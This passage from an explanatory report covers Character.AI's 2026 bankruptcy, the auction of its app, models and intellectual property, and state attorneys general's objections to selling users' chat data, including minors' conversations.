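On 12 October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy under Chapter 11, which lets a business keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. It had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The lawsuits probably added to its financial trouble, but the company's explanation gives little support to the idea that liability alone caused the bankruptcy.

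The auction had two winners, the company reported in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the app, brand and AI models with a bid worth more than $32 million. The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney, which had demanded a year earlier that Character.AI remove Disney characters, will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims.

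The bids therefore bring in at most about $45 million in cash, less than the company owes. The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says the company also asked the court to let it sell its assets free of existing claims, as far as the law allows. If the court agrees, people with claims against the old company may have to share what is left with its other creditors. The threat of damages is a weaker deterrent for a start-up that may not survive to pay them than for Meta or OpenAI.

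The sale included users' conversations. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that 42 attorneys general moved to block it. They say the data include chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Harrison Dupré also reports that the company tried to keep the backer of Smirks and Pangs secret until a judge made it name Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, reports that a draft contract for bidders had left out all nine privacy conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia wanted.

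Character.AI says that the buyer will keep running the app and that the sale excludes the accounts and data of users under 18. But the company can exclude only the accounts it knows belong to children, so if Kentucky is right about false dates of birth, the new owner will also receive some children's conversations. The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on the sales for 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month.
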